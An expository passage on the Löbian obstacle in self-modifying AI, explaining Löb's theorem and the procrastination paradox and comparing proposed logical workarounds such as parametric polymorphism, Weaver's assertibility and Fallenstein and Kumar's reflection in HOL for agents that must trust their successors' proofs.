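An agent can check the proofs its successor has already found, but not the ones the successor will find later, so it needs a general argument that whatever the successor proves will be true. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) tried to write down this argument in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* and found that the most straightforward version fails, even when the successor reasons exactly as the agent does. They named the problem the *Löbian obstacle* after the logician Martin Löb, who published the theorem behind it in 1955.

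### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose our payment planner reasons in a fixed proof system T, which includes ordinary arithmetic and some axioms about bank accounts and electricity companies. Its goal, G, is that the user's electricity stays on this month. Let Do(a) stand for the statement that the planner takes action a. The planner follows one rule:

Take action a only if T proves Do(a) → G.

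The arrow means "if … then". The planner acts only when T proves that the action achieves the goal G, and it accepts any such action rather than looking for the best one. If T is sound, whatever it proves is true, so every action the planner takes achieves G.

We want the planner to be able to use the same short argument about its successor. If it can, and every later successor can too, the rule *tiles*, meaning that agents with the rule will approve successors with the rule indefinitely. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* gives a similar account of trust between agents with the same axioms, describing it as a formal proof that whatever the later agents conclude will be true.

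To use this argument, the planner has to reason about proofs as well as payments. In 1931, Kurt Gödel showed how to represent statements and proofs as numbers, which turns "there is a proof of φ in T" into a claim about numbers that T can express. Logicians write this claim as □φ. It differs from φ itself, since an unsound system proves some false statements.

### From "provable" to "true"

The planner now considers an action a, which is to build a faster successor with the same goal, proof system and rule, and to hand over the account. Let Do′(b) stand for the statement that the successor takes action b. From the successor's code, the planner can prove that the successor will follow the rule:

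Do(a) → for all b: Do′(b) → □(Do′(b) → G)

In words, if the planner builds the successor, then any action the successor takes will be one that it has proved to achieve the goal. But the planner needs to prove that these actions really will achieve the goal:

Do(a) → for all b: Do′(b) → G

It would then only have to show that the successor will do something, since a successor that finds no proofs takes no action.

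The successor's actions appear in both formulas only under "for all b", so the planner never has to name a payment that the successor will make. This is how the formalism satisfies Vinge's principle. For instance, the planner may check that the successor's code can't send a payment until a proof has passed the proof checker, but it is not allowed to run the successor in advance to see what it pays. If it could list all the successor's future actions, it could check the proof for each one and wouldn't need a general argument.

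The two formulas differ by a single □. To get from the first to the second, the planner has to prove this:

for all b: □(Do′(b) → G) → (Do′(b) → G)

It is one instance of the *soundness schema*, □φ → φ, which gives a separate statement for each φ. Each statement is true if T is sound, and the planner already behaves as if they were all true, because it acts on whatever T proves. One might therefore expect T to be able to prove them.

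### Löb's theorem

*Löb's theorem* is that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only for statements φ that it can already prove. An example is the open problem from the first section, whether there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. T can prove "if T proves that there are infinitely many such pairs, then there are" only if T can prove that there are infinitely many such pairs.

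The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □, which hold for any proof system that includes enough arithmetic and has axioms a computer can recognise.

- *Checking:* if T proves φ, then T proves □φ. A proof is a finite list of lines, and T can confirm by arithmetic that the list obeys the rules.
- *Combining:* T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ). A proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ together make a proof of ψ.
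- *Checking the check:* T proves □φ → □□φ. This is the first fact again, but now as a theorem of T.

We also need a sentence that refers to itself, much as Moser and colleagues needed a program that refers to its own text. For any φ, Gödel's methods provide a sentence L for which T proves

L ↔ (□L → φ).

L is therefore equivalent to "if T proves this sentence, then φ". Now assume that T proves □φ → φ. Each of the following lines is then a theorem of T:

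1. L → (□L → φ). This is one half of the definition of L.
2. □(L → (□L → φ)). Line 1 is a theorem, so by checking, T proves that it is provable.
3. □L → □(□L → φ). This follows from line 2 by combining.
4. □L → (□□L → □φ). Combining again splits the second half of line 3.
5. □L → □□L. This is checking the check.
6. □L → □φ. Line 4 requires both □L and □□L, but by line 5 the first implies the second.
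7. □φ → φ. This is our assumption.
8. □L → φ. Lines 6 and 7 together give this.
9. L. Line 8 is exactly what L is equivalent to, so T proves L.
10. □L. Line 9 is a theorem, so by checking, T proves that it is provable.
11. φ. Line 8 turns line 10 into φ.

The first six lines are theorems for any φ, true or false. We first use the assumption at line 7, and four lines later we have a proof of φ that doesn't depend on what φ is about.

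*Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, an earlier result, is the special case of Löb's theorem where φ is "0 = 1". Since 0 doesn't equal 1, □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to "T does not prove 0 = 1", or that T is *consistent* (free of contradictions). By Löb's theorem, if T proves this statement, then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's result. It can't prove its own soundness either, because a sound system is consistent.

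This is no reason to think T is unsound. We may have excellent reasons to believe it is sound, and a stronger system may prove it. A proof of T's consistency within T wouldn't reassure us much anyway, because an inconsistent system proves everything, including its own consistency.

### What this does to the planner

The planner needs the soundness schema for all of the successor's actions at once, so we have to extend Löb's theorem slightly. Let φ(b) be any statement about b, and suppose that T proves

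for all b: □φ(b) → φ(b).

A proof of "for all b, φ(b)" gives a proof of φ(b) for any particular b. T can therefore prove that if the general statement is provable, each case is provable, and by our supposition each case is then true. So T proves that if the general statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, T proves the general statement.

For the planner, φ(b) is Do′(b) → G, which says that if the successor takes action b, the goal is achieved. The planner can prove that the successor's proofs about its own actions are reliable only if it can already prove that all the successor's actions achieve the goal. But the reliability of those proofs was supposed to establish that conclusion, so the argument is circular.

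The same problem affects the gate that requires a proof with each new payment guard. We assumed that the proofs were right when we concluded that this gate keeps the balance from falling below zero. If the proofs are in T, T can't prove this assumption. By Löb's theorem, T could prove "every guard that provably meets the specification does meet it" only if it could prove that every guard meets the specification, including one that approves every payment. So if a gate that requires proofs in T also demands a proof that any new gate will admit only guards that meet the specification, it can't approve a faster gate that also requires proofs in T.

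This obstacle arises when a guarantee depends on what a successor concludes. It does not affect our proof about the original guard, because that proof never relied on the planner's reasoning.

It also doesn't depend on the planner having an all-or-nothing goal. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that deals in expected utility. The agent has a *fallback policy*, a default such as "do nothing", and a *suggester*, an intelligent program that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a proof in T that

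EU(action) ≥ EU(fallback).

The agent checks the proof and takes the action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback action. If T is sound, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, however bad the suggester is.

Suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, whose fallback policy is at least as good as the old one. The successor will take either its own fallback action or one that comes with a proof that it is at least as good. To use the successor's proofs, the agent again has to show in T that what T proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it could do this only if T proved that every possible action was at least as good as the new fallback, which would make the new fallback the worst possible policy. Fallenstein and Soares point out that we don't want T to prove that. The agent therefore rejects the successor, although anyone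 who believes T is sound can see that the rewrite is safe.

In this model, keeping the same code also counts as choosing a successor. The obstacle can therefore arise even for an agent that never rewrites itself and only has to show that it can safely postpone a decision.

### A chain of trust that runs out

A stronger system can prove that a weaker one is sound. Let T(0) be some trusted proof system. Let T(1) have the same axioms plus the soundness schema for T(0), so that T(1) can prove that whatever T(0) proves is true. Adding the soundness schema for T(1) gives T(2), and so on, with each new system able to prove the soundness of the one before it.

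A planner that reasons in T(7) can approve a successor that reasons in T(6), because the step that failed before is now an axiom. That successor can approve one that reasons in T(5), and so on. After seven rewrites, the latest successor reasons in T(0) and can't use this argument to approve another. Fallenstein and Soares give this example and don't find the solution "particularly satisfactory".

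We could start much higher, at T(1,000,000), which allows a million rewrites and is not hard to define because the axioms follow a simple pattern. We can also go past all the finite levels by using *ordinals*, which extend the counting numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then eventually ω + ω and much larger ones. Let T(ω) combine the axioms of all the finite levels. It can vouch for T(n) for any finite n, because it includes the axioms of T(n + 1).

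But the successor has to use one particular system. If a planner in T(ω) chooses T(1,000) for its successor, the chain has a thousand rewrites left after that. A planner that began in T(ω + 2) could go to ω + 1, to ω, to 1,000 and then down to 0 one step at a time, in 1,003 rewrites. At ω it could choose a number far larger than 1,000, but it has to choose one. Every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so any chain of this kind ends, whatever ordinal it starts from.

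This might be good enough if we only wanted a very long chain, since a planner could choose a number of rewrites larger than it could ever carry out. The more serious problem is that every successor reasons in a weaker proof system than its predecessor, while the purpose of self-improvement is to become more capable.

### What a weaker system can no longer prove

Logicians have a good example of a theorem that is lost in one step down this ladder. A *Goodstein sequence* starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. To get the next number, we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Then we write the result using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4 and subtract 1, and continue like this. If we start with 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is

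3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

If we start with 4, which is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, but this sequence also reaches 0, after more than 10^121,000,000 steps. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that *Peano arithmetic*, the standard set of axioms for whole numbers, isn't strong enough to prove this.

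Peano arithmetic comes remarkably close. For any particular starting number, it can prove that the sequence reaches 0. It can even prove the following:

for all n: □(the sequence that starts with n reaches 0).

Peano arithmetic proves that, for every n, it can prove that the Goodstein sequence starting at n reaches zero. It can't get from there to Goodstein's theorem, which says that every such sequence does reach zero. If T(0) is Peano arithmetic, then T(1) can, because its axioms include the soundness schema for T(0), which says that whatever T(0) proves is true. A planner needs the same step to trust its successor, since it has to get from "my successor proved that this action is safe" to "this action is safe".

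Suppose the planner runs a program only if it can prove that the program will always stop. Using T(1), the planner can approve a program that takes any number from the user and computes its Goodstein sequence until it reaches 0. Its successor, using T(0), would have to reject that program, although it could approve a separate version for each starting number.

Few users need a program like this. Whether Goodstein's theorem is lost also depends on where the ladder starts. If T(0) is ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, even the lowest level proves it. But each step down from T(n + 1) to T(n) still loses at least the theorem that T(n) is consistent. We don't know whether the lost theorems would ever matter to an agent's work, and an agent whose successors are supposed to make discoveries it can't foresee has no easy way to find out in advance.

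### What a solution would have to provide

Designers could build a planner that skips the argument about truth and simply compares code, approving any successor that has the same proof checker and the same rule. The successors would behave well if T is sound. But the planner would be approving them because they resemble it, without having shown that the electricity will stay on. It would also have no basis for judging a successor with better axioms or a very different design, such as the AI Fallenstein and Soares mention, which spreads itself over many computers so that no single part does the job of the original agent.

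Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want more than a rule for approving copies. They set four requirements for a solution:

- *Indefinitely tiling trust:* an agent can approve a successor that can approve another, and so on without limit, and the agents' trust in proofs doesn't shrink along the way.
- *Coherent quantified belief:* what an agent believes about all numbers fits with what it believes about each one. Peano arithmetic falls short of this, because it proves that every case of Goodstein's theorem is provable but can't prove the theorem.
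- *Reflective trust:* an agent can rely on its own reasoning, including conclusions that it has yet to reach.
- *Naturalistic trust:* an agent treats itself and its successors as parts of the world, and trusts their reasoning on the same grounds as it would trust any other reliable process, such as a calculator that it finds on a desk.

The last requirement rules out a special exemption for the agent's own code. If the planner finds a machine that prints only theorems of T, it should be able to rely on the printouts for the same reason it relies on its successor.

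Gödel's methods make it possible to add an axiom to T asserting that T, with the new axiom included, is sound. By Löb's theorem the resulting system proves everything, even though the axiom would seem to meet all four requirements. An agent that used the system could prove that emptying the account keeps the electricity on. Fallenstein and Soares also argue informally that an agent that trusts its later decisions too readily can put off an important task forever. Any repair therefore has to give the agent more trust in its successors than T does, but less than the new axiom would.

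### How far the obstacle reaches

Löb's theorem is proven, but it is unclear how much it matters for AI. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff don't claim that the obstacle will prevent anyone from building a self-improving AI, or that real agents will be theorem provers. An AI system might trust its own later judgement without proof, as people do, but we have no good formal account of when such trust is justified. Someone could build a system that trusts its successors and works well for a long time, and still be unable to explain why it should keep working after the next rewrite.

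Fallenstein and Soares agree that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they give two reasons for studying proof-based agents anyway. First, source code is a natural subject for formal proof, so a self-improving AI would probably use some kind of logic when it needed very high confidence about a later version's code. Second, agents that don't use proofs may have similar problems. Fallenstein and Soares cite a system that replaced proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but allowed the same endless postponement as the proof-based agents.

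The first reason seems stronger for a system written as ordinary code than for one whose behaviour comes from training. A proof that a neural network's successor will act only on valid proofs would require both systems to act on proofs, and current networks don't. The second reason depends on how closely the problems of other kinds of reasoning resemble this one, which has to be worked out case by case.

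Some research has since moved away from proofs. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) look for conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility will keep their properties over time. They credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but add that he didn't show that such agents would approve their successors.

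## Logical ways round the obstacle and what each costs

Löb's theorem implies that a consistent proof system can't show that everything it proves is true. But researchers have found several systems that give an agent some trust in its successors. A good system also mustn't give too much trust, and a thought experiment about a button shows what can go wrong if one does.

### The procrastination paradox

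Suppose an agent wants somebody to press a button at some time, and doesn't mind when. Each day, the current agent either presses the button or waits and builds an agent for the next day, and this can go on forever. Every agent follows the same rule: it looks for a proof, up to some maximum length, that a later agent will press the button, then waits if it finds one and presses the button if it doesn't.

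Suppose also that each agent can prove that the next agent's proof system is sound. Today's agent can then reason as follows:

1. Tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it will have proved that a later agent will press the button.
3. Its proof system is sound, so in that case a later agent will press the button.
4. Either way, somebody will press the button after today, so I can wait.

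Every later agent can use the same argument, so no agent ever presses the button. This is the *procrastination paradox*. Each agent has proved a false statement, even though it followed the rules of its own system.

*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that makes this precise. If every theory in an infinite series includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, then all of them have only *nonstandard models*. A model is a structure in which a theory's axioms are true, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones (0, 1, 2 and so on). In a nonstandard model, somebody can press the button on a day that comes after every ordinary day. The theories may be free of contradictions, but none of them is true of the ordinary numbers.

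In the comments on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that the agents' argument is a faulty induction because it has no base case. If the world ends on day 100, the last agent can't prove that a later one will press the button, so it has to press the button itself. The reader doubted that agents in real life could keep leaving the task to later ones forever. The reply was that a person can see immediately that the button will stay unpressed unless somebody presses it, so a system that misses this doesn't capture how people reason about such cases.

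The post's author also thought discounting might solve the problem. If each day's delay makes the result 1 per cent less valuable, waiting is worth at most 99 per cent as much as pressing now, so an agent that wants the best result will press. But the author wasn't sure we should value the future this way, because it would imply that a wonderful civilisation that lasted long enough and then died would be almost as good as one that lasted forever.

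A deadline or a discount rate makes the agent press this button, but it doesn't make an unsound proof system sound. We therefore need to check each way round the Löbian obstacle for two faults. An agent may still be unable to approve a safe successor, or it may approve one for a false reason. Fallenstein and Soares found that straightforward designs in their model of self-improving agents had one fault or the other.

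### An endless series of theories

Herreshoff found a series of theories, H(0), H(1), H(2) and so on, that never runs out as the ladder in the previous section did. Each consists of Peano arithmetic and an extra axiom for every statement φ:

(n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory) → (if H(n + 1) proves φ, then φ).

A computer can check whether any particular number encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory (ZFC). If set theory is consistent, no number does, so H(n) can prove that n doesn't, and therefore that whatever H(n + 1) proves is true. A planner that uses H(0) can approve a successor that uses H(1), which can approve one that uses H(2), and so on forever. Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule this out, because no theory in the series proves its own soundness.

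But the theories prove something false. Let N be the statement "some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in set theory", and let X be "for every n, H(n) proves N". We can show that X is true:

1. Suppose that Peano arithmetic proves X. Every H(n) includes Peano arithmetic, so it proves X too. In particular, H(n) proves that H(n + 1) proves N.
2. By its extra axiom, H(n) then proves that if n does not encode a contradiction, N is true.
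3. If n does encode a contradiction, N is true anyway. H(n) therefore proves N.
4. This holds for every n, so if Peano arithmetic proves X, then X is true.
5. Peano arithmetic can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves X.

This is the button argument again, with each theory proving N by relying on the next theory's proof of N. Without the condition on n, the same steps with "0 = 1" in place of N would show that every theory in the series is inconsistent. The condition lets the theories avoid a contradiction by proving instead that the series stops somewhere.

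H(0) is consistent as long as set theory is. By Gödel's second theorem, we can add N to set theory without creating a contradiction. In that extended theory, some number m encodes a contradiction, so the extra axioms of H(m) have no effect and H(m) is as sound as Peano arithmetic. H(m − 1) adds only the true claim that H(m) is sound, so it is sound too, and the same reasoning applies at each step down to H(0). The extended theory therefore proves that H(0) is consistent. If H(0) contained a contradiction, the extended theory could also verify the proof of that contradiction, and would then be inconsistent.

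The false belief could affect what an agent does. For example, a program could search through all numbers for a contradiction in set theory and press the button when it finds one. A planner that uses H(0) can prove that this program will press the button, so it may start the program and do nothing else.

A consistent theory that includes Peano arithmetic can prove false claims about what a program will *eventually* do, but any claim it proves about what a program will *never* do is true. Suppose it proves that a program never makes an overdraft, but the program does make one. The overdraft happens after a finite number of steps, so the theory can also prove that it happens by working through those steps. The theory would then contain a contradiction, so it would not be consistent.

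*An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* (Fallenstein, 2013) presents a less ambitious but useful series of theories, developed with Paul Christiano, that don't prove the false theorem. Each theory proves that the next is consistent but not that it is sound. A planner that used them could trust its successor's proofs that a program will never overdraw the account, but not its successor's proofs that a program will eventually pay a bill.

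### An unspecified number of steps

Fallenstein also found a way for an agent and all its successors to use the same theory, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff describe in their 2013 paper under the name *parametric polymorphism*. We add to Peano arithmetic a symbol κ (kappa), which stands for some whole number that the theory doesn't specify. Call the new theory P. It has an extra axiom for every statement φ(κ), which may or may not mention κ:

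if κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

Whatever P proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose that our planner acts only when P proves that its action will cause no overdraft within κ steps, and that it is considering a successor that follows the same rule.

The planner can prove that the successor will act only if P proves that no overdraft will follow within κ steps of the successor's action. By the extra axiom, if κ > 0, there really will be no overdraft within κ − 1 steps of that action. Building the successor takes one step, during which nobody makes a payment, so there will be no overdraft within κ steps of the planner's decision. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which an overdraft could occur. The planner therefore approves the successor. The successor can approve the next agent in the same way, without the proof system ever getting weaker.

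P is sound whichever whole number κ stands for, and we can prove this by induction:

- *κ = 0:* The extra axioms apply only if κ > 0, so they have no effect, and the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true.
- *From n to n + 1:* Suppose that all the axioms are true when κ = n. Everything P proves is then true when κ = n. When κ = n + 1, the extra axioms claim only that what P proves is true of κ − 1, which is n. They are therefore true as well.

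Löb's theorem doesn't produce a contradiction here because P proves its own soundness only on the condition that κ > 0. It can't prove that κ > 0, since everything it proves is also true when κ = 0. The planner can therefore prove that its actions are safe for κ steps, but not that they are safe for ten steps, or even one. People who accept the induction know that the planner's theorem is true for every value of κ, so they can conclude that its actions are safe for any number of steps, which the planner can't prove in P.

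Goodstein's theorem shows the same limit. P can prove "if κ > 0, every Goodstein sequence reaches 0", because Peano arithmetic proves that each case is provable. But P can't prove the theorem without the condition κ > 0.

If an agent uses P and its goal is for somebody to press the button within κ steps, it will press the button. To justify waiting, the agent would have to prove in P that if it waits, somebody will press the button within κ steps. That statement would have to be true when κ = 0, but then somebody must press the button now, and a waiting agent doesn't. This case provides the base case that was missing from the paradox, but it also prevents sensible delays, such as charging a battery first, unless the designers allow some fixed extra time in the goal.

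### A weaker notion than truth

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, starts with a machine that may take some action once it has proved a statement φ. The machine builds an assistant that uses the same proof system S, and the assistant reports that it has proved φ. The machine still can't act, because it knows only that φ is provable in S. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows in advance that every line will be correct. If the proof is extremely long, the machine may never act.

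Weaver shows that the obvious remedy, letting the machine act on "S proves φ" as well as on φ, doesn't cover every case. The machine might prove "either φ is true or S proves φ" without being able to prove either half. Another possible remedy, deleting every mention of provability from what the machine proves, can turn a true statement into a false one. For example, Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Deleting the mentions of provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1".

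Weaver also proves that no consistent system can fully meet the requirement of coherent quantified belief. Let A(g) be the statement that the number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in S. S can prove that A(g) is provable for every g, because either g doesn't encode such a proof, which a finite check will confirm, or S is inconsistent and proves everything. If S could always infer "every case is true" from "every case is provable", it would prove its own consistency.

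His solution replaces provability with *assertibility*. A statement is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it, which need not be a proof in any particular formal system. Let W(φ) stand for "φ is assertible". Some of Weaver's axioms describe how W combines with "and", "or", "if", "some" and "all". For example, if W holds for every case of a general statement, it holds for the general statement. Another axiom, *capture*, is

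φ → W(φ).

Weaver leaves out the reverse, W(φ) → φ, because accepting it would mean endorsing every justification in advance, including any that relied on this same principle. He also doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

Including the reverse would lead to a contradiction, as a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible" shows. If L is true, then it is not assertible, but by capture it is assertible, so L must be false. With W(L) → L as an axiom, it would follow that L is not assertible. That is equivalent to L, so L would also be true. Without the axiom, we can't infer from L's falsity that L is not assertible, so this second contradiction doesn't arise.

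A system with these axioms can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. One of its axioms is that all its other axioms are assertible, and capture makes that axiom assertible too. If W holds for the premises of an inference, it also holds for the conclusion, so it holds for every line of every proof. Weaver then adds the rule that W(φ) permits any action that φ would permit. When the assistant reports a proof of φ, the machine infers W(φ) and acts without checking the proof's lines.

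The rule is safe if the original axioms of arithmetic are true. Weaver proves that in this case the system never proves W(φ) for a false statement φ of arithmetic. Consistency isn't enough, because if the original axioms include the false claim that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the system is consistent but still proves W(0 = 1).

The drawback is that the machine can prove only that its actions are warranted, not that they will work. Nothing in the system justifies treating a warrant as a good reason to act, because all the axioms about W would still hold if every statement, including 0 = 1, counted as assertible. The reason to trust the rule is Weaver's theorem, which the designers have to accept from outside the system.

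An assistant that only proves theorems is easier to trust than a successor that acts. For successors, Weaver introduces an endless list of constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, in which each constant is one more than the next. The first agent may act if it can prove that its action leads to W(W(…W(G)…)), where G is its goal and W appears κ₁ times. The second agent needs κ₂ layers. The first agent can prove that the second will act only on a proof, and that such proofs are assertible. This adds one layer to the second agent's κ₂, giving the κ₁ layers that the first agent needs.

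κ₁ can't be an ordinary whole number, because repeatedly subtracting 1 would eventually take it below 0. The system is consistent because any single proof uses only finitely many of the constants. Weaver says his construction, like the two in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, has a "nonstandard flavor", and he thinks this is probably unavoidable.

The derivation requires each agent to show that the next will take some action based on a proof, but that action could be building yet another agent. The derivation therefore allows an endless series of agents to each build the next without ever pressing the button. Weaver's other suggestion avoids this by forbidding the second agent to act, so that it serves only as a theorem prover. For a self-modifying machine, this could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

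### Giving up some self-knowledge

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents with logics of knowledge and belief. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that Löb's theorem applies to these logics too, if the agent can consider sentences that refer to themselves. The proof also assumes that the agent knows everything that follows from what it knows, knows all the theorems of the logic, and knows that it knows whatever it knows. The last assumption, called *positive introspection*, is written Kφ → KKφ, where Kφ means that the agent knows φ.

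In S5, the most common logic of knowledge, positive introspection follows from *negative introspection*, the principle that an agent that doesn't know something knows that it doesn't. S5 also has the axiom Kφ → φ, that whatever an agent knows is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent then knows every statement. Similarly, KD45, the usual logic of belief, requires that an agent never believe a contradiction, but Löb's theorem implies that it does.

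Ahrenbach keeps the principles that knowledge is true and that beliefs are consistent, but drops both kinds of introspection, so his agents don't always know what they know. He replaces introspection with a weaker condition on belief, which differs between his two logics. In one, an agent believes φ only if it doesn't rule out that it knows φ. The other requires only that the agent's knowledge doesn't rule out that it knows φ. A stronger condition, that an agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge, would bring back positive introspection for belief and with it the obstacle.

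These logics appear to give the planner the trust it wanted, because every agent knows that whatever any agent knows is true. But they have a problem that doesn't depend on Löb's theorem. Let L be equivalent to "I don't know L", which is the kind of sentence that Ahrenbach wants his agents to be able to consider:

1. If the agent knows L, then L is true, so the agent doesn't know L. It therefore doesn't know L.
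2. That is what L is equivalent to, so L is true.
3. We have just proved L, and the agent knows every theorem, so it knows L. This contradicts step 1.

Logicians call this the *knower paradox*. It doesn't use introspection, so dropping introspection doesn't avoid it. Ahrenbach's logics of knowledge can be consistent only if they leave out such sentences or also weaken another axiom. The paradox doesn't affect his treatment of belief, but there the agents don't have to believe that their beliefs are true, so they lack the trust the planner needed.

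The approach also doesn't suit an agent that acts only on proofs. If "the agent believes φ" means that a fixed proof system proves φ, positive introspection is a fact about arithmetic, so we can't drop it.

A system could also give up knowledge of its own code. *Self-referential theories* (2020) explains that an idealised machine that knows only truths can't know both that it is truthful and what its own code is. If it knew its code, it could turn "I know φ" into a statement about numbers and build a sentence like L. William Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has *some* code, without knowing which. Not knowing its code would be an odd restriction for a self-modifying agent, since its code is what it most needs to reason about.

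### Paying with larger infinities

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements the idea of trusting a weaker system in working software. It uses HOL4, a proof assistant for higher-order logic, and two copies of that logic. The "outer" copy is the one HOL4 runs, and the "inner" copy is a mathematical description of the same logic inside it. For almost any statement φ, the software can prove in the outer logic that if the inner logic proves φ, then φ is true.

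By an earlier theorem, whatever the inner logic proves is true in every model of its axioms. The software then builds a particular model and proves that φ means the same in that model as it does outside. By Gödel's second theorem, the outer logic can't prove that any such model exists without further assumptions. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an uncountable infinity so large that we can't reach it by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it can't prove that such a cardinal exists.

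The inner logic can't use this assumption, so the method works only once. With two such cardinals, one larger than the other, the outer logic can accept proofs that assume one. In general, n + 1 of them let it accept proofs that assume n, which is the same ladder as in the previous section. Fallenstein and Kumar get round this by also counting updates, much as Fallenstein did with κ.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a new version. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, and any later versions it allows, will protect the file for t updates. The system installs v only with a proof of this statement:

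for every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then Safe(t, v).

Suppose there are t + 1 such cardinals and we want to show that the original system is safe for t + 1 updates. Any version v that it installs comes with a proof that assumes only t cardinals. The outer logic can show that this proof's conclusion is true, so v is safe for t updates. Installing v is itself an update, which makes t + 1 in total. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover. The original system therefore meets the same condition that its successors must meet, provided that someone has also verified the rest of its code.

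To conclude that the file is safe forever, we have to assume that there are t nested inaccessible cardinals for every t. This follows from the existence of a *Mahlo cardinal*, a larger infinity that set theorists often assume. The conclusion is true as long as the assumptions are consistent, even if no such cardinals exist, because "the file is never overwritten" is a claim about what a program will never do.

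Existing software sometimes avoids the problem by requiring a weaker guarantee. The Milawa theorem prover will replace its whole proof checker if it is given a proof that the new checker accepts only statements that were already provable with the old one. This doesn't require a proof that the old checker was sound. The new checker can be much faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't. Fallenstein and Kumar would like to require instead that whatever the new checker accepts is true.

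### The suggester-verifier design

Fallenstein and Kumar intended this method for the kind of agent that Fallenstein and Soares describe, in which an untrusted suggester must prove that its proposal is at least as good as a default. A short program called the *verifier*, which the designers can prove correct, checks the proof. This design has the same structure as our payment guard, except that the verifier checks a proof about consequences instead of comparing two numbers. The agent needs the cardinal-based method when the suggester proposes a successor of the same design.

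Kumar and Fallenstein (2017), in *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning*, describe their attempt to build such an agent for Botworld, a simulated grid in which robots can inspect, destroy, construct and program other robots. The agent had to replace itself with a provably safe agent of the same overall design, where "safe" could mean that a certain robot survives. By 2017, they had formally described Botworld, designed the agent and written part of a proof that the design was correct, but they had not finished the self-improving agent itself.

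Some of the difficulties were practical. The suggester's proof had to include its own copy of Botworld, the utility function and the machinery for trusting other proofs, and their software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. Kumar and Fallenstein thought the agent was possible, but even for a small simulated world whose rules they knew completely, they expected it to take about four more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had gone into the tools they used.

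The five approaches compare as follows on the four requirements from the previous section:

| Approach | Trust tiles indefinitely | Coherent quantified belief | Reflective trust | Naturalistic trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's endless series | Yes, but agents can put off a goal forever | No: it rules out each number but proves that some number encodes a contradiction | Yes, if the later self uses a later theory | Only for machines that use a later theory |
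| Parametric polymorphism | Yes, but each agent proves safety only for κ steps | Only on the condition that κ > 0 | Yes, with κ − 1 in place of κ | Yes, with κ − 1 in place of κ |
| Weaver's assertibility | Yes, but agents may put off a goal forever | For what is assertible, not for what is true | For what is assertible | For what is assertible |
| Ahrenbach's logics | For knowledge, but inconsistent with self-reference | Not covered | For knowledge, with the same problem; not for belief | For knowledge, with the same problem |
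| Fallenstein and Kumar's cardinals | Yes, if there are enough cardinals for every number of updates | For proofs that assume fewer cardinals | For proofs that assume fewer cardinals | For proofs that assume fewer cardinals |

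## Trusting a future self by probability instead of proof

The agents in the previous section act only on proofs, but people usually trust their later judgement on weaker grounds. Someone who puts off a decision until tomorrow may think she will probably judge it better then, without proof that she will be right. Löb's theorem doesn't directly rule out this kind of trust, because it concerns a system that proves "if I prove φ, then φ is true", a statement that allows for no errors. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a system that gives probability 1 to everything it can prove. Because probability 1 doesn't entail truth, such a system might be able to endorse itself without contradicting Gödel's theorems.

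An agent that trusts itself in this way has to reason about its own probabilities, and self-reference causes problems there too.

### Probabilities that refer to themselves

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that no language rich enough for arithmetic can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. The most popular remedy is a hierarchy of languages, each of which defines truth for the one below. Another is to accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. In MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász object that this leaves many useful statements about self-reference undefined, and that the language cannot express which ones.

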